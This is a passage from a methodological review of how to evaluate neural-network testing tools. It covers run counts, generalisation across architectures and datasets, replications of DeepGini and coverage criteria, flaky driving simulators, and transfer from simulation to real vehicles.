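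The ceiling also depends on the task. Zhou and colleagues used short problems and a low temperature of 0.3. One of Bjarnason and colleagues' agents solved 34.4% of 500 tasks, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. For that agent, the same reasoning gives a ceiling of about 2, so repetition could narrow the interval by almost 30%.

Whether to repeat also depends on what a new item costs, since someone may have to write, label or check it. The best number of runs per item is

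runs per item = √((variance within items × cost of a new item) / (variance between items × cost of one run))

At the median ceiling, a new item that costs 12 times as much as a run justifies two runs per item, and one that costs 73 times as much justifies five. Estimating these variances requires running some items more than once, and Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three runs per item.

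## Testing whether a finding holds for other architectures and datasets

A tool can outperform another in all 30 runs on a digit classifier and still do worse on a network that classifies photographs. More runs on the digit classifier only make the result for that classifier more certain. To find out how far the result extends, an evaluator has to compare the tools on other architectures and datasets.

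### Choosing subjects

The evaluator should start by naming the population the claim is about, such as "classifiers of natural photographs with an accuracy above 90%". This determines which subjects belong in the study. Testing on an MNIST network, for example, would provide little evidence about this population. Researchers often make claims about a broader population than they tested. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella, 2026) reports that researchers usually present test selection methods as suitable for neural networks in general, but evaluate them mostly on image classifiers.

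Subjects are a sample, just as images and assessors are. Suppose tool A beats tool B on every subject in a study, and the evaluator drew the subjects at random from the population. With 95% confidence, the share of the population on which A doesn't win is then below

1 − 0.05^(1 / number of subjects)

If tool A beats tool B on every subject (a network and its dataset) in a random sample, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on the share of the population where B is better is 53% for 4 subjects, 26% for 10 and 10% for 30. Four wins out of four are therefore compatible with B being better for half the population. The real uncertainty is larger, because researchers tend to use networks and datasets that are easy to download rather than a random sample.

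The sample also has to let researchers separate the effect of the network from that of the dataset. In the invented example below, each figure is the average number of valid failures a tool finds per hour.

| | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | A 60, B 40 | A 50, B 30 |
| Transformer | A 30, B 45 | A 20, B 35 |

Tool A finds 20 more failures than tool B on each of the two convolutional networks, but 15 fewer on each of the two transformers. Averaged over all four subjects, A finds 40 failures and B finds 37.5. B is therefore the better choice for testing transformers, even though A has the higher average.

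To save work, an evaluator might test only the convolutional network on digits and the transformer on photographs. Tool A would come out ahead on digits and behind on photographs, and the evaluator would probably conclude that A is unsuitable for photographs. The full table shows that A's lead depends only on the architecture, not on the dataset.

In *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) studied how neuron coverage changes with a network's depth, but they tested each architecture on only one dataset. Their small LeNet networks classified MNIST digits, while their larger VGG and ResNet networks classified CIFAR-10 photographs. At a threshold of 0.75, coverage rose from 24% to 67% as the LeNets grew from 5 to 7 layers, but fell from 48% to 42% as the VGG networks grew from 11 to 19. The architecture, the dataset or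 the type of layer added could each explain the difference. Training the LeNets on CIFAR-10 and the VGG networks on MNIST would have separated the effect of architecture from that of the dataset.

If training every combination of architecture and dataset takes too much compute, a partly crossed design is a reasonable compromise. In the original DeepGini study, Feng and colleagues used four architectures and four datasets but only 8 of the 16 possible pairings. Each architecture appeared with two datasets and each dataset with two architectures. This design allows some comparisons in which only the dataset or only the architecture changes, although the untested combinations could behave differently.

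To test whether the tools' ranking changes, the evaluator compares A's lead between subjects. In the example, the lead is 20 on convolutional networks and −15 on transformers, a difference of 35. If each tool has ten independent runs per subject with a standard deviation of 10, this difference has a standard error of about 6.3, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. Statisticians call such a difference an interaction. An interaction doesn't prove that the ranking reverses, because A could lead by 20 on one subject and by 5 on the other. To show a reversal, both leads must be clearly different from zero and have opposite signs. Both conditions hold here, since each lead has a standard error of about 4.5.

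To compare many tools, researchers often use the Friedman test, which ranks the tools on each subject and checks whether their average ranks differ. If two tools each beat the other on about half the subjects, their average ranks will be similar, so the test can give a non-significant result even when the differences on individual subjects are large. Evaluators should therefore publish the results for each subject.

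### Ten hazards in 30 papers

How researchers train and retest their networks also affects whether a result will hold elsewhere. For *Hazards in Deep Learning Testing* (2023), Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues collected 86 papers from 2018 to 2022 and checked the 30 from leading software engineering venues for ten hazards. The counts below leave out papers to which a hazard didn't apply, but include papers that didn't mention data augmentation or the tuning of settings.

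| Hazard | How it can mislead | Papers affected |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated networks | Newer networks may already avoid the errors | 7 of 30 |
| Only networks without protection against adversarial inputs | Attacks succeed too easily, and any defense looks effective | 22 of 24 |
| No data augmentation (adding altered copies of training images) | The tool gets credit for the benefit of having more data | 12 of 14 |
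| Untuned training settings | A badly trained network has errors that are easy to find | 12 of 14 |
| Unsuitable measures, such as the number of misclassified inputs | Near-copies of one failure inflate the result | 16 of 30 |
| Data leakage: retesting on the starting images behind the retraining data | The network seems to have improved more than it has | 7 of 9 |
| Weak attacks and no common baselines | The network seems robust because the test is easy | 22 of 30 |
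| No comparison with longer training | Extra training alone might explain the improvement | 7 of 9 |
| No data augmentation during retraining | Ordinary augmentation might work as well as the tool | 6 of 9 |
| No comparison with adversarial training (training on adversarial inputs) | The standard defense might work better | 8 of 8 |

No paper fully met the researchers' standard on any hazard that applied to it, but the standard is demanding. For example, the 23 papers that avoided outdated networks still fell short because they used common networks instead of the best available. The last count is uncertain because only four or five of the 30 papers tried to make a network more robust.

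Several of the hazards concern retraining, but 21 of the papers never used a tool's inputs to improve a network. Ghamizi and colleagues consider this omission a weakness because they define testing as finding or creating errors that can help improve the network. The hazards of retraining matter less to someone who only has to decide whether a network is good enough to release, because that decision doesn't require retraining it.

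### Six networks trained on the same photographs

Ghamizi and colleagues then used six CIFAR-10 networks to test how much the hazards matter. They randomly divided 1,000 test images into 40 groups and calculated the Spearman correlation between each testing measure and each network's accuracy across the groups. A measure that identifies groups with many errors should have a strong negative correlation with accuracy. The table gives the results for unaltered images.

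| Network and training | Neuron coverage | Density-based surprise | Distance-based surprise | DeepGini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, 28 layers, ordinary training | 0.08 | −0.77 | −0.79 | 0.14 |
| ResNet, 50 layers, adversarial training | 0.69 | 0.83 | −0.82 | 0.75 |
| WideResNet, 28 layers, adversarial training with unlabeled images | 0.34 | −0.09 | −0.88 | 0.20 |
| WideResNet, 70 layers, adversarial training with unlabeled images and augmentation | 0.47 | 0.91 | −0.85 | 0.75 |
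| WideResNet, 70 layers, robust training with large-scale augmentation | 0.25 | −0.83 | −0.89 | 0.47 |
| WideResNet, 28 layers, robust training with large-scale augmentation | 0.05 | −0.11 | −0.93 | 0.71 |

With 40 groups, a correlation is significant at the 5% level only if its absolute value is at least about 0.31. Only distance-based surprise gave consistent results. A tester who relied on density-based surprise would pick the groups with the most errors on two networks, the groups with the fewest errors on two others, and groups close to random on the remaining two.

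These changes also depend on how a network was trained and on its size. Three of the networks are 28-layer WideResNets, and among them density-based surprise had a correlation of −0.77 after ordinary training but close to zero after either type of robust training. The two networks in the last rows had the same type of training but different sizes, and their correlations were −0.83 and −0.11. An evaluator should therefore vary training method and network size as well as architecture family.

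The tool's own settings can also reverse a result. For the network with a correlation of 0.91, using 300 features instead of 100 to calculate density-based surprise changed the correlation to −0.84. Weiss and Tonella warn in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization* that the standard software for this density estimate is numerically unstable. Some of the reversals may therefore come from the calculation rather than the networks.

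The DeepGini column is hard to believe. The score rises as a network becomes less certain, so a positive correlation means that the network made fewer errors on the groups it was less certain about. Other studies found the opposite. Ghamizi and colleagues don't comment on the sign and may have reversed the score in the calculation.

They also report that no measure correlated with accuracy on corrupted images, such as blurred or darkened ones. Three of the 24 correlations exceeded 0.31 in absolute value, but about one would be expected to do so by chance. The study is good evidence that density-based surprise can fail when the network changes. It can't show whether distance-based surprise is reliable in general, because all six networks classified the same photographs.

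The retraining experiments showed that a tool can easily be credited with improvements it didn't cause. The ResNet's accuracy rose from 87.0% to 88.6% when the retraining data included images selected by DeepGini, but training it for longer on the original data raised its accuracy to 93.5%. On another network, data leakage increased the accuracy measured after coverage-guided retraining from 88.0% to 95.2%. The choice of attack had an even larger effect on measured accuracy. After retraining guided by neuron coverage, the ordinary WideResNet classified 67.9% of images correctly under a weak attack but only 23.8% under a strong one.

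Ghamizi and colleagues conclude that plain adversarial training always improved robustness the most. Their results support this for four of the six networks. On the other two, training on images selected by a testing measure did slightly better, for example 66.2% compared with 64.8% under the strong attack.

### DeepGini on new subjects

DeepGini ranks inputs by 1 minus the sum of their squared class probabilities. To measure how well this works, Feng and colleagues used APFD, the average percentage of faults detected:

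APFD = 1 − (sum of the positions of misclassified inputs) / (number of inputs × number misclassified) + 1 / (2 × number of inputs)

Suppose a network misclassifies 2 of 10 inputs, and a prioritizer puts them in positions 1 and 4. The APFD is 1 − 5/20 + 1/20 = 0.80. A random order averages 0.50. The best order, with the errors in positions 1 and 2, scores only 0.90, and the worst scores 0.10. In general, the highest possible score is 1 minus half the error rate, so raw scores are not comparable between networks with different error rates. Feng and colleagues therefore normalized them:

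normalized APFD = (APFD − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

The example gives (0.80 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.875. This is also the probability that a randomly chosen error comes before a randomly chosen correct answer, so it has the same meaning as the Vargha-Delaney effect size. APFD counts every misclassified input as a separate fault, even if many are near-copies.

Feng and colleagues published APFD results for only one network, a LeNet on MNIST. DeepGini scored 0.984 on ordinary tests, while the coverage criteria scored between 0.02 and 0.66. Weiss and Tonella repeated the comparison with their own code. They trained 32,200 networks, 100 for each of four datasets and the rest for retraining experiments. The datasets were MNIST, CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and IMDB (film reviews, which a transformer classified as positive or negative).

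They also replaced the adversarial inputs in the original study with corrupted ones. An adversarial attack usually stops as soon as the network's answer changes, which leaves the probabilities of the old and new answers close together. DeepGini gives such inputs high scores, so testing on adversarial inputs favors it. On MNIST, DeepGini had scored 0.991 when the test set included adversarial inputs, but it scored 0.878 with corrupted ones.

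The next table gives the average APFD on unaltered test data.

| Prioritizer | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGini | 0.982 | 0.864 | 0.709 | 0.735 |
| 1 − highest probability | 0.982 | 0.864 | 0.708 | 0.735 |
| Entropy of the probabilities | 0.982 | 0.860 | 0.710 | 0.735 |
| Distance-based surprise | 0.925 | 0.767 | 0.612 | 0.662 |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 0.438 | 0.425 | 0.489 | 0.266 |

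DeepGini's advantage over coverage and surprise held on all four datasets and remained significant after a correction for 741 comparisons. Neuron coverage did worse than a random order. But DeepGini did no better than 1 minus the highest predicted probability, which takes even less computation. Feng and colleagues had mentioned entropy as an alternative but not compared it with DeepGini.

The CIFAR-10 networks classified only about 69% of the test images correctly, although other researchers had long used networks with more than 90% accuracy. At this error rate, the highest possible raw APFD is about 0.85. Weiss and Tonella don't mention normalizing their scores. If the scores are raw, DeepGini's normalized scores are about 0.80 on CIFAR-10 and 0.78 on IMDB, which reverses their order in the table. Their results also contradict those of Ghamizi and colleagues, who found distance-based surprise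 far more reliable than DeepGini on CIFAR-10.

The benefit for retraining was much smaller. On Fashion-MNIST with corrupted images, accuracy was 72.2% before retraining, 75.2% after retraining with randomly selected images and 76.5% with DeepGini's selection. Without the random baseline, readers would have attributed the full gain of 4.3 percentage points to DeepGini, although its ranking added only 1.3. Across all datasets, its advantage over random selection ranged from 0.07 to 1.30 points.

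### Coverage on new subjects

Yang and colleagues repeated a 2020 study by Yan and colleagues that questioned the value of coverage. They added a larger network, ResNet-56, and EuroSAT, a dataset of satellite images with a higher resolution than those in the original datasets. Three of the architectures classified both CIFAR-10 and EuroSAT images, so this part of the study has a crossed design.

Researchers gradually added coverage-raising images to the training data and retrained the networks at each step. None of their measures of network quality improved steadily as coverage rose. When they compared retraining on failures that raised coverage with retraining on failures that didn't, none of 11 quality measures differed significantly (p-values between 0.079 and 0.487). Gradient-based methods also found significantly more failures than coverage-driven methods did.

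These results agree with the original study and weaken the objection that it used only small networks and low-resolution images. But Yang and colleagues report a single p-value for each comparison, so readers can't tell whether the ranking changes between CIFAR-10 and EuroSAT. The lack of significant differences also doesn't prove that the two sets of failures are equally useful for retraining.

### From photographs to program code

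Asgari and colleagues tested methods from image classification on 17 fine-tuned language models for code, the largest with about 7 billion parameters. Each method selected inputs for experts to label, usually 200, either to find as many failures as possible or to estimate the model's accuracy. The models had to recognize whether two pieces of code do the same thing, detect security vulnerabilities or identify technical debt (shortcuts that make code harder to maintain). The researchers repeated every selection 30 times.

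| Finding for image classifiers | Result for code models |
|---|---|
| DeepEST and RHC sampling, which favor inputs likely to fail, are among the best methods for finding failures | Carried over |
| Low confidence is the best sign of a likely failure | Carried over, with a small gap between the top two probabilities about equally good |
| Simple random sampling is often among the best ways to estimate accuracy | Did not carry over, since two methods that sample from separate risk groups did better |
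| Distance-based surprise is the best guide for estimating accuracy | Carried over only in some settings, with other surprise measures better overall |

The advantage over random sampling was modest. For vulnerability detection, the typical error of the accuracy estimate was 0.034 with random sampling and 0.030 with the better of the two new methods, which is guided by density-based surprise. Because sampling error falls with the square root of the number of labels, random sampling would need about 28% more labels to match that method. RHC sampling, which was good at finding failures, had an error of at least 0.125 on the same task. A tester who wants both an accuracy estimate and many failures may therefore need two separate samples.

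The results for finding failures include a reversal like the one in the invented example. The table gives the typical number of failures among 200 inputs that DeepEST chooses using each measure.

| Guide for DeepEST | Technical debt | Vulnerabilities | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance-based surprise | 119 | 75 | 97 |
| Low confidence | 102 | 95 | 98 |
| None (random sampling) | 80 | 77 | 78 |

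Distance-based surprise and low confidence look equally good as guides on average, but distance-based surprise found 17 more failures on technical debt and 20 fewer on vulnerabilities, where it did no better than random sampling.

Differences between the models, rather than between the tasks, may explain this reversal. Nine models identified technical debt and five detected vulnerabilities, but only two base models appeared in both groups. All the models with several billion parameters were used only for technical debt. Seven of the nine technical debt models could also assign several labels to the same code, so the probability of the top label is a weaker indicator of whether the whole answer is right. Testing the same models on both tasks would help separate these explanations.

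The results of the overall significance tests are also less certain than they appear. Asgari and colleagues treated each combination of model, task and number of selected inputs as a separate case. This gives 85 cases from 17 models and five sample sizes, but the five results for each model are not independent. The study uses only three datasets, so it provides limited evidence about other code tasks.

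### What small networks reveal about larger models

The networks in these studies range from a digit classifier with 3,246 parameters to code models with about 7 billion. The leading models of 2026 are much larger, and most of them write text instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes. DeepGini needs a probability for each class, so it can't score a written answer directly. Asgari and colleagues excluded code generation for this reason and because it requires a different definition of failure. The results are more relevant when a large model must answer "yes" or "no" and the tester can see the probabilities of both answers.

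Limited access also restricts the comparison, because measuring coverage requires a model's internal outputs, and the surprise measures require its training data too. Outside testers usually have neither for closed models, so evidence about these tools is mainly relevant to developers and people who use open models.

Some findings have held across a wide range of model sizes. Ren and colleagues found that coverage in language models of up to 7 billion parameters responds to altered inputs whether or not they cause errors, consistent with results for small image classifiers. This makes the same weakness likely in larger models, but other findings may not extend this far. For example, the correlation for density-based surprise changed from −0.11 to −0.83 between two WideResNets of different sizes with the same type of training.

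A tester can often check a prioritizer directly on the model they want to use. Suppose people label 300 randomly chosen inputs and find 30 errors. If the prioritizer's score were unrelated to the errors, its normalized APFD would be about 0.50, with a standard error of 0.06. A result of 0.75 would therefore be convincing evidence that the score works for this model and this type of input. This check tells the tester more about their own model than results on MNIST do.

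### Narrow claims and mechanisms

The cautious approach is to limit the claim to the networks and datasets studied, for example "distance-based surprise identified groups with many errors on six CIFAR-10 networks". The reversals for density-based surprise show why this caution is reasonable. But a claim this narrow is of little use to someone with a different network, and developers would have to re-evaluate every tool whenever they retrained a model.

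Understanding why a result occurs can justify a wider claim. In the IMDB experiment, DeepGini, the highest probability and entropy all had exactly the same APFD. With two classes and a highest probability of p, the DeepGini score is

1 − p² − (1 − p)² = 2p(1 − p)

When a classifier has two classes and gives the more likely one probability p, Gini impurity, entropy and 1 − p all fall as p rises from 0.5 to 1, so they rank inputs in the same order. This is true whatever the network's size or architecture, so it doesn't need testing on further networks. The ranking is useful only if the network tends to be less certain when it is wrong, which has to be checked.

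Even a plausible explanation for a finding needs to be tested. Yan and colleagues found that retraining with gradient-based methods doesn't repair the failures that coverage-driven tools uncover. They attributed this to the tools' use of rotation, blurring and other changes that gradient-based methods can't make. Yang and colleagues replicated the finding on new subjects, but their results contradicted the explanation. Retraining still didn't repair the failures when they restricted a coverage-driven tool to changes in brightness, contrast, noise and individual pixels.

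An evaluator who proposes a mechanism should therefore use it to predict where the tool will do badly, and then test the tool there. DeepGini should lose its advantage on adversarial inputs if the attack continues until the network gives the wrong class a high probability. There is also no clear justification for using DeepGini on models that can assign several labels, because their probabilities don't have to add up to one. Two labels with probabilities of 0.9 each and a third with 0 give a score of 1 − 0.81 − 0.81 = −0.62. Raising the third probability to 0.5 makes the model as uncertain as possible about that label, so the score should rise, but it falls to −0.87. Yet on technical debt, where most of the models were of this type, DeepEST guided by DeepGini found about 103 failures among 200 inputs, compared with 80 for random sampling. The original argument for DeepGini doesn't explain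 this success, so there is little basis for expecting it on other models that assign several labels.

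## Moving from stored datasets to simulators and real systems

When a network steers a car, each steering command changes the camera images the network receives next. Most of the tools covered so far give a network one stored or altered input at a time, so they can't show the consequences of a wrong answer. Simulators can, but the same simulated test may pass in one run and fail in the next.

### One prediction at a time or a whole drive

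In offline testing, the evaluator gives the network recorded inputs and compares each output with a stored answer. For a steering network, the inputs are video frames and the stored answers are the steering angles that the human driver chose. The network's output doesn't affect the next frame. In online testing, the network controls the car, usually in a simulator, and its errors can accumulate or cancel out.

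Suppose two networks both have an average error of 1°, but one errs alternately left and right while the other always errs to the left. Offline testing gives them the same score. But at 30 km/h, a car whose direction is off by 1° drifts sideways by about 15 cm per second, so the second network could be a meter off course after seven seconds. Or it might correct the drift once the lane is off-center in the image. The recorded video can't show whether it would, because the human driver stayed near the center of the lane.

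In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) compared offline and online testing on three public steering networks, Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda. They generated 90 scenarios that together covered every pair of values of 32 attributes, such as weather and road shape. A network failed a scenario online if the car strayed more than about a meter from the center of its lane. It failed offline if its average steering error was at least 2.5°. They derived this limit from a car traveling at 30 km/h for 2.7 seconds, a cautious estimate of a driver's reaction time. The car covers 22.5 meters, so an error of 2.5° moves it sideways by 22.5 × sin(2.5°) ≈ 1 meter.

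| Network | Passed both | Failed only online | Failed only offline | Failed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 40 | 1 | 36 |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 57 | 0 | 15 |
| Komanda | 13 | 53 | 1 | 23 |

Offline testing missed 150 of the 224 online failures (67%). In one scenario, the steering error was below 1° on every image, but the car ended up more than 1.5 meters from the center.

The abstract states that large offline errors always led to safety violations online, but the table contains two exceptions, both close to the limits and on roads too short for the car to drift further. Much of the agreement could also be due to chance, because the networks failed online in at least 80% of the scenarios. If the 76 offline failures had been spread over the scenarios at random, about 64 would have coincided with online failures, while 74 actually did.

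This result concerns the average error over a whole drive, so it doesn't show that a failure on a single image is dangerous. DeepXplore gives an example of such a failure, in which a network turned toward the guardrail on a darker picture. At 20 frames per second and 30 km/h, a car travels only 42 cm before the next frame, which the network may handle correctly. To find out whether such a failure matters, an evaluator has to darken the whole drive and let the network steer.

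Haq and colleagues also looked for conditions in which offline tests, which take fewer resources, could replace online ones, using more than 700 scenarios and about 350 hours of simulation. Their best rule for predicting when the two would agree was right only 71% of the time, and it applied to just one of the networks. They argue that offline testing is enough when the network's output doesn't affect its later inputs, as in a system that only warns the driver.

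### Why the same simulated test can pass and fail

A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails although nobody has changed the test or the system. Some simulators include deliberate randomness, for example in the behavior of other drivers, and a fixed seed makes this repeatable. Other variation is unintended and harder to control:

- Many simulators use game engines, which run tasks in parallel to produce images quickly. The order in which the tasks finish can vary.
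- Rounding differences can shift another car by a tiny distance, which may decide seconds later whether two cars collide.
- A program that relies on the computer's clock instead of simulated time behaves differently on a slow or busy machine.
- The simulator may have bugs. In one scenario, a car drove through a street barrier in every run, but the simulator CARLA reported anywhere from zero to five collisions.

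*On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) reports that positions in repeated CARLA runs deviated from their average by up to 59 cm. The deviation stayed within 1 cm only when the computer was at most 75% busy and the run ended at the first collision.

In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) distinguish two kinds of flakiness. A test is soft flaky if a measurement, such as the smallest distance to another car, varies between runs, and hard flaky if the verdict changes between pass and fail. They ran 1,000 random tests ten times each in four setups, and 100 tests in a fifth, which used the slower driving network Transfuser. The table gives the share of hard flaky tests for each requirement.

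| Simulator and driving system | Stay in lane | Keep clear of vehicles | Keep clear of objects and sidewalk | Reach the destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, built-in driver | 6% | 7% | 16% | 4% |
| CARLA, Pylot (several networks) | 1% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| CARLA, Transfuser (one network) | 40% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| BeamNG, built-in driver | 67% | 74% | 33% | 23% |
| BeamNG, built-in driver, empty single-lane road | 1% | – | – | – |

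The last two rows have the same simulator and driver, but the share of flaky lane-keeping tests falls from 67% to 1% on an empty road. The two setups also measured lane keeping somewhat differently. Even so, flakiness depends on the scenarios as well as the simulator, so an evaluator can't apply one BeamNG figure to other scenarios. Soft flakiness doesn't always matter. Transfuser's final distance to its destination varied noticeably in 98 of 100 tests, but the verdict never changed.

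Amini and colleagues watched videos of 40 flaky tests. In some, the variation was plausible, such as a car that hit another vehicle in only some of the runs. In others it was physically impossible. In eight tests the car suddenly began to spin, and in one the streets disappeared.

In *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025) ran 128 CARLA scenarios ten times each with the driving network TransFuser++ and classified 40 (31%) as potentially flaky. Their larger follow-up, *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, used a newer version of CARLA and found 96 flaky scenarios out of 220 (44%). In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, the first study found no flaky scenarios out of 200 and the second found 3 out of 1,000. The driving systems and scenarios also differed between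 the simulators, so the choice of simulator may not explain the whole gap.

These percentages are not directly comparable with those of Amini and colleagues. Osikowicz and colleagues counted a scenario as flaky if the number of violations differed between runs, so a scenario in which the car collided twice in one run and three times in another would count as flaky even though it failed both times. The share of scenarios that changed between pass and fail is therefore probably lower.

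The follow-up also traced where the runs began to differ. Each record alternates between sensor readings and driving commands. The simulator caused the difference if it first appears in a reading, and the driving system caused it if it first appears in a command that follows identical readings. (The paper's general rule reverses these causes, but its examples are correct.) In 217 of the 220 CARLA scenarios, the runs differed within the first three readings, which suggests that the difference comes from how the simulator sets up the scene.

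### How often to rerun a test

If a scenario fails with probability p in each run, the chance of at least one failure in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The number of runs needed to see a failure with a given confidence is therefore

n = log(1 − confidence) / log(1 − p), rounded up

| Failure probability per run | Runs needed for 95% confidence | Chance that ten runs include a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 99.9% |
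| 30% | 9 | 97% |
| 20% | 14 | 89% |
| 10% | 29 | 65% |
| 5% | 59 | 40% |
| 1% | 299 | 10% |

As a rule of thumb, Osikowicz and colleagues recommend checking a simulator by running at least 30 scenarios ten times each, which takes 25 hours if a run lasts five minutes. This is enough to show whether flakiness is common, but ten runs will miss about a third of the scenarios that fail one time in ten.

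The same formula applies after a repair. Suppose a scenario used to fail in 30% of runs, and the retrained network passes it five times. An unchanged network would do so 17% of the time, so the developer needs nine passes before concluding that the retraining helped. The formula assumes runs are independent. If a busy computer causes the failures, runs made at the same time may fail together, so it is better to spread them out.

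A test generator that runs each scenario once also tends to select scenarios that failed by chance. If 1,000 scenarios each have a 2% probability of failing, the generator will report about 20 failures. Rerunning each of those 20 scenarios ten times would produce only about 4 failures in 200 runs. The evaluator should therefore estimate the failure probability from new runs and exclude the run that found the failure.

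Reruns can also distort a comparison between tools. In Amini and colleagues' experiments, random testing found between 12 and 888 more failures when it ran each scenario several times and kept the worst result than when it ran each scenario once. Some increase is almost guaranteed, since an extra run can't improve a scenario's worst result. A tool that reruns its scenarios would therefore appear better at finding failures than an equally good one that doesn't, unless the evaluator reruns both tools' scenarios equally often.

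To save time, Amini and colleagues trained classifiers to predict after a single run whether a test is soft flaky. The classifiers reached F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 82% to 96% on three setups. But the training data came from thousands of reruns, so the classifiers save time only for someone who will use the same setup for a long time.

Some researchers have discarded flaky tests, which is easier but risky. A scenario in which two cars narrowly miss each other is likely to be flaky, but a safety tester wants to keep it. Reporting that it failed in, say, 3 of 10 runs preserves this information.

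### Shortening a failing test when failures are flaky

A simulated failure may follow thousands of events, most of them unrelated to it. Delta debugging finds a shorter test by removing part of the input and rerunning the rest. If the failure still occurs, the algorithm keeps the shorter version and continues. It stops when removing any single remaining element would make the failure disappear.

This works badly with flaky tests. Suppose a failure occurs in half the runs, and the algorithm tries ten removals that don't affect it. With one run per removal, the chance that it accepts all ten is 0.5¹⁰, or 0.1%. If it runs the test five times per removal and accepts the removal when at least one run fails, the chance rises to 73%, but it could also accept a removal that makes the failure much rarer.

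In *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026) remove parts of a failing test and compare the kind of failure and its statistical properties over repeated runs. Their basic algorithm makes this comparison after every removal, which takes too long for slow simulations. A faster algorithm tries several removals first, repeats runs only when necessary and returns to an earlier version of the test if the check fails. A third algorithm also looks for stable moments in the simulation from which a shorter test can start.

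They tested the algorithms on three systems with different main sources of randomness: an elevator controller (its search algorithm), a wheeled robot (the simulator and its communication software) and a robot arm (the network that generates its movements). The shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals, which makes them useful for debugging. But a higher failure rate doesn't mean that the original situation is more dangerous, because the shortened test describes a different situation. The higher rate also needs to be confirmed in fresh runs, since an algorithm that keeps versions that failed often will partly select some that did so by chance.

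### Requiring several simulators to agree

Rerunning a test can't reveal an error that a simulator makes every time. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) therefore presents MultiSim, a tool that runs each test on two simulators while searching for failures and favors roads on which a lane-keeping system fails in both. The researchers then counted a failure as valid if it occurred in BeamNG, Donkey and Udacity, the three simulators they used.

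On average, 70% of MultiSim's failures met this standard, compared with 47% for searches on a single simulator. An older method, which searches on two simulators separately and merges the results, reached 65%. MultiSim had a larger advantage over this method in the number of such failures, finding up to 3.4 times as many.

"Valid" has an unusual meaning here, because a failure that occurs in only one simulator can still come from a recognizable road. In one example, the car stayed in its lane in Udacity but left it in Donkey and BeamNG. The rule would discard this failure, although Udacity's result may be the wrong one. Suppose each simulator has an 80% chance of showing a failure caused by a real weakness and a 10% chance of producing a false one. If the simulators are independent, requiring all three to agree removes 99.9% of the false failures but also 49% of the real ones.

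Simulators may share simplifications, such as clean road markings or perfect cameras, so they are not fully independent. A network that fails on such images could fail in all three simulators and still drive well on a real road. Agreement between simulators is convergent evidence in Campbell and Fiske's sense only to the extent that the simulators work differently. Evaluators should therefore separately report failures that occur in only some simulators, instead of discarding them.

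To save time, *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) trains a classifier to predict whether a fast, simplified simulator and a slow, detailed one will give the same verdict on a scenario. If so, the scenario runs only in the fast one. In the same amount of time, this method found on average 2.1 times as many failures confirmed by the detailed simulator as a search using that simulator alone, with 31% fewer detailed simulations. When the classifier wrongly predicts agreement, the search can waste time on a failure that occurs only in the fast simulator or miss one that would occur only in the detailed simulator. The study treats the detailed simulator as the standard, so it provides no evidence that the confirmed failures would happen on a road.

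### From the simulator to the road

A simulator can misrepresent what the camera records, how the vehicle moves or how other road users behave. Haq and colleagues checked the first by matching 92 simulated drives with parts of a real video that had similar steering angles, then comparing each network's average error on the two. The errors differed by at most 2.5° in 96% of the pairs for Autumn, 97% for Komanda and 66% for Chauffeur. In all of the other pairs for Chauffeur, the error was larger on the simulated images, so some of its failures in the simulator may be artifacts.

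Haq and colleagues conclude that simulated images are a reliable substitute, but the 2.5° limit is generous. The networks' average errors on the full real video were only 0.9° to 1.4°, so Autumn's error could almost quadruple in the simulator and the results would still count as consistent. The real video showed only sunny weather, whereas the online scenarios included snow, rain and fog. Because this comparison was offline, it provides no evidence about how the simulated car responds to steering.

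Evidence from other machines is mixed. According to Haq and colleagues, earlier research on robots found that simulation revealed most of the bugs known from outdoor tests, as well as several that outdoor tests could not have detected. *SensoDat* (2024), which presents a dataset of simulated drives, mentions that drones behave differently in simulated tests than in reality. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco describe an earlier experiment in which two simulators together predicted the failures of a digital twin better than either did alone. A digital twin is a virtual model of a particular physical system, so this result doesn't show how the physical vehicle would behave.

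A failure found only in simulation can support a claim such as "this network left its lane in 8 of 10 runs of this scenario in BeamNG". It is also a good reason to inspect the recording and, if nothing impossible happens in it, to try the scenario on a test track. It doesn't establish how often the network would fail in traffic. Haq and colleagues chose scenarios to cover combinations of attributes, so Autumn's 84% failure rate is not an estimate of how often it would fail on ordinary roads.

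Suppose an evaluator runs 1,000 scenarios in simulation. To measure how well the results transfer to the physical vehicle, the evaluator has to repeat both failed and passed scenarios with that vehicle.

| Result in the simulator | Scenarios | Repeated on a track | Failed on the track | Estimated failures among all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 100 | 20 | 14 | 70 |
| Passed | 900 | 20 | 2 | 90 |

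An evaluator who repeated only the simulated failures would report that 70% of them transferred. The second row suggests that the simulator also missed 90 of the 160 physical failures. This estimate is very uncertain, because 2 failures in 20 are compatible with a failure rate anywhere from 1% to 32%, or about 11 to 285 missed failures. Additional track time would therefore be better spent on scenarios that passed in the simulator.

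## Validating tools that explain a network's internals

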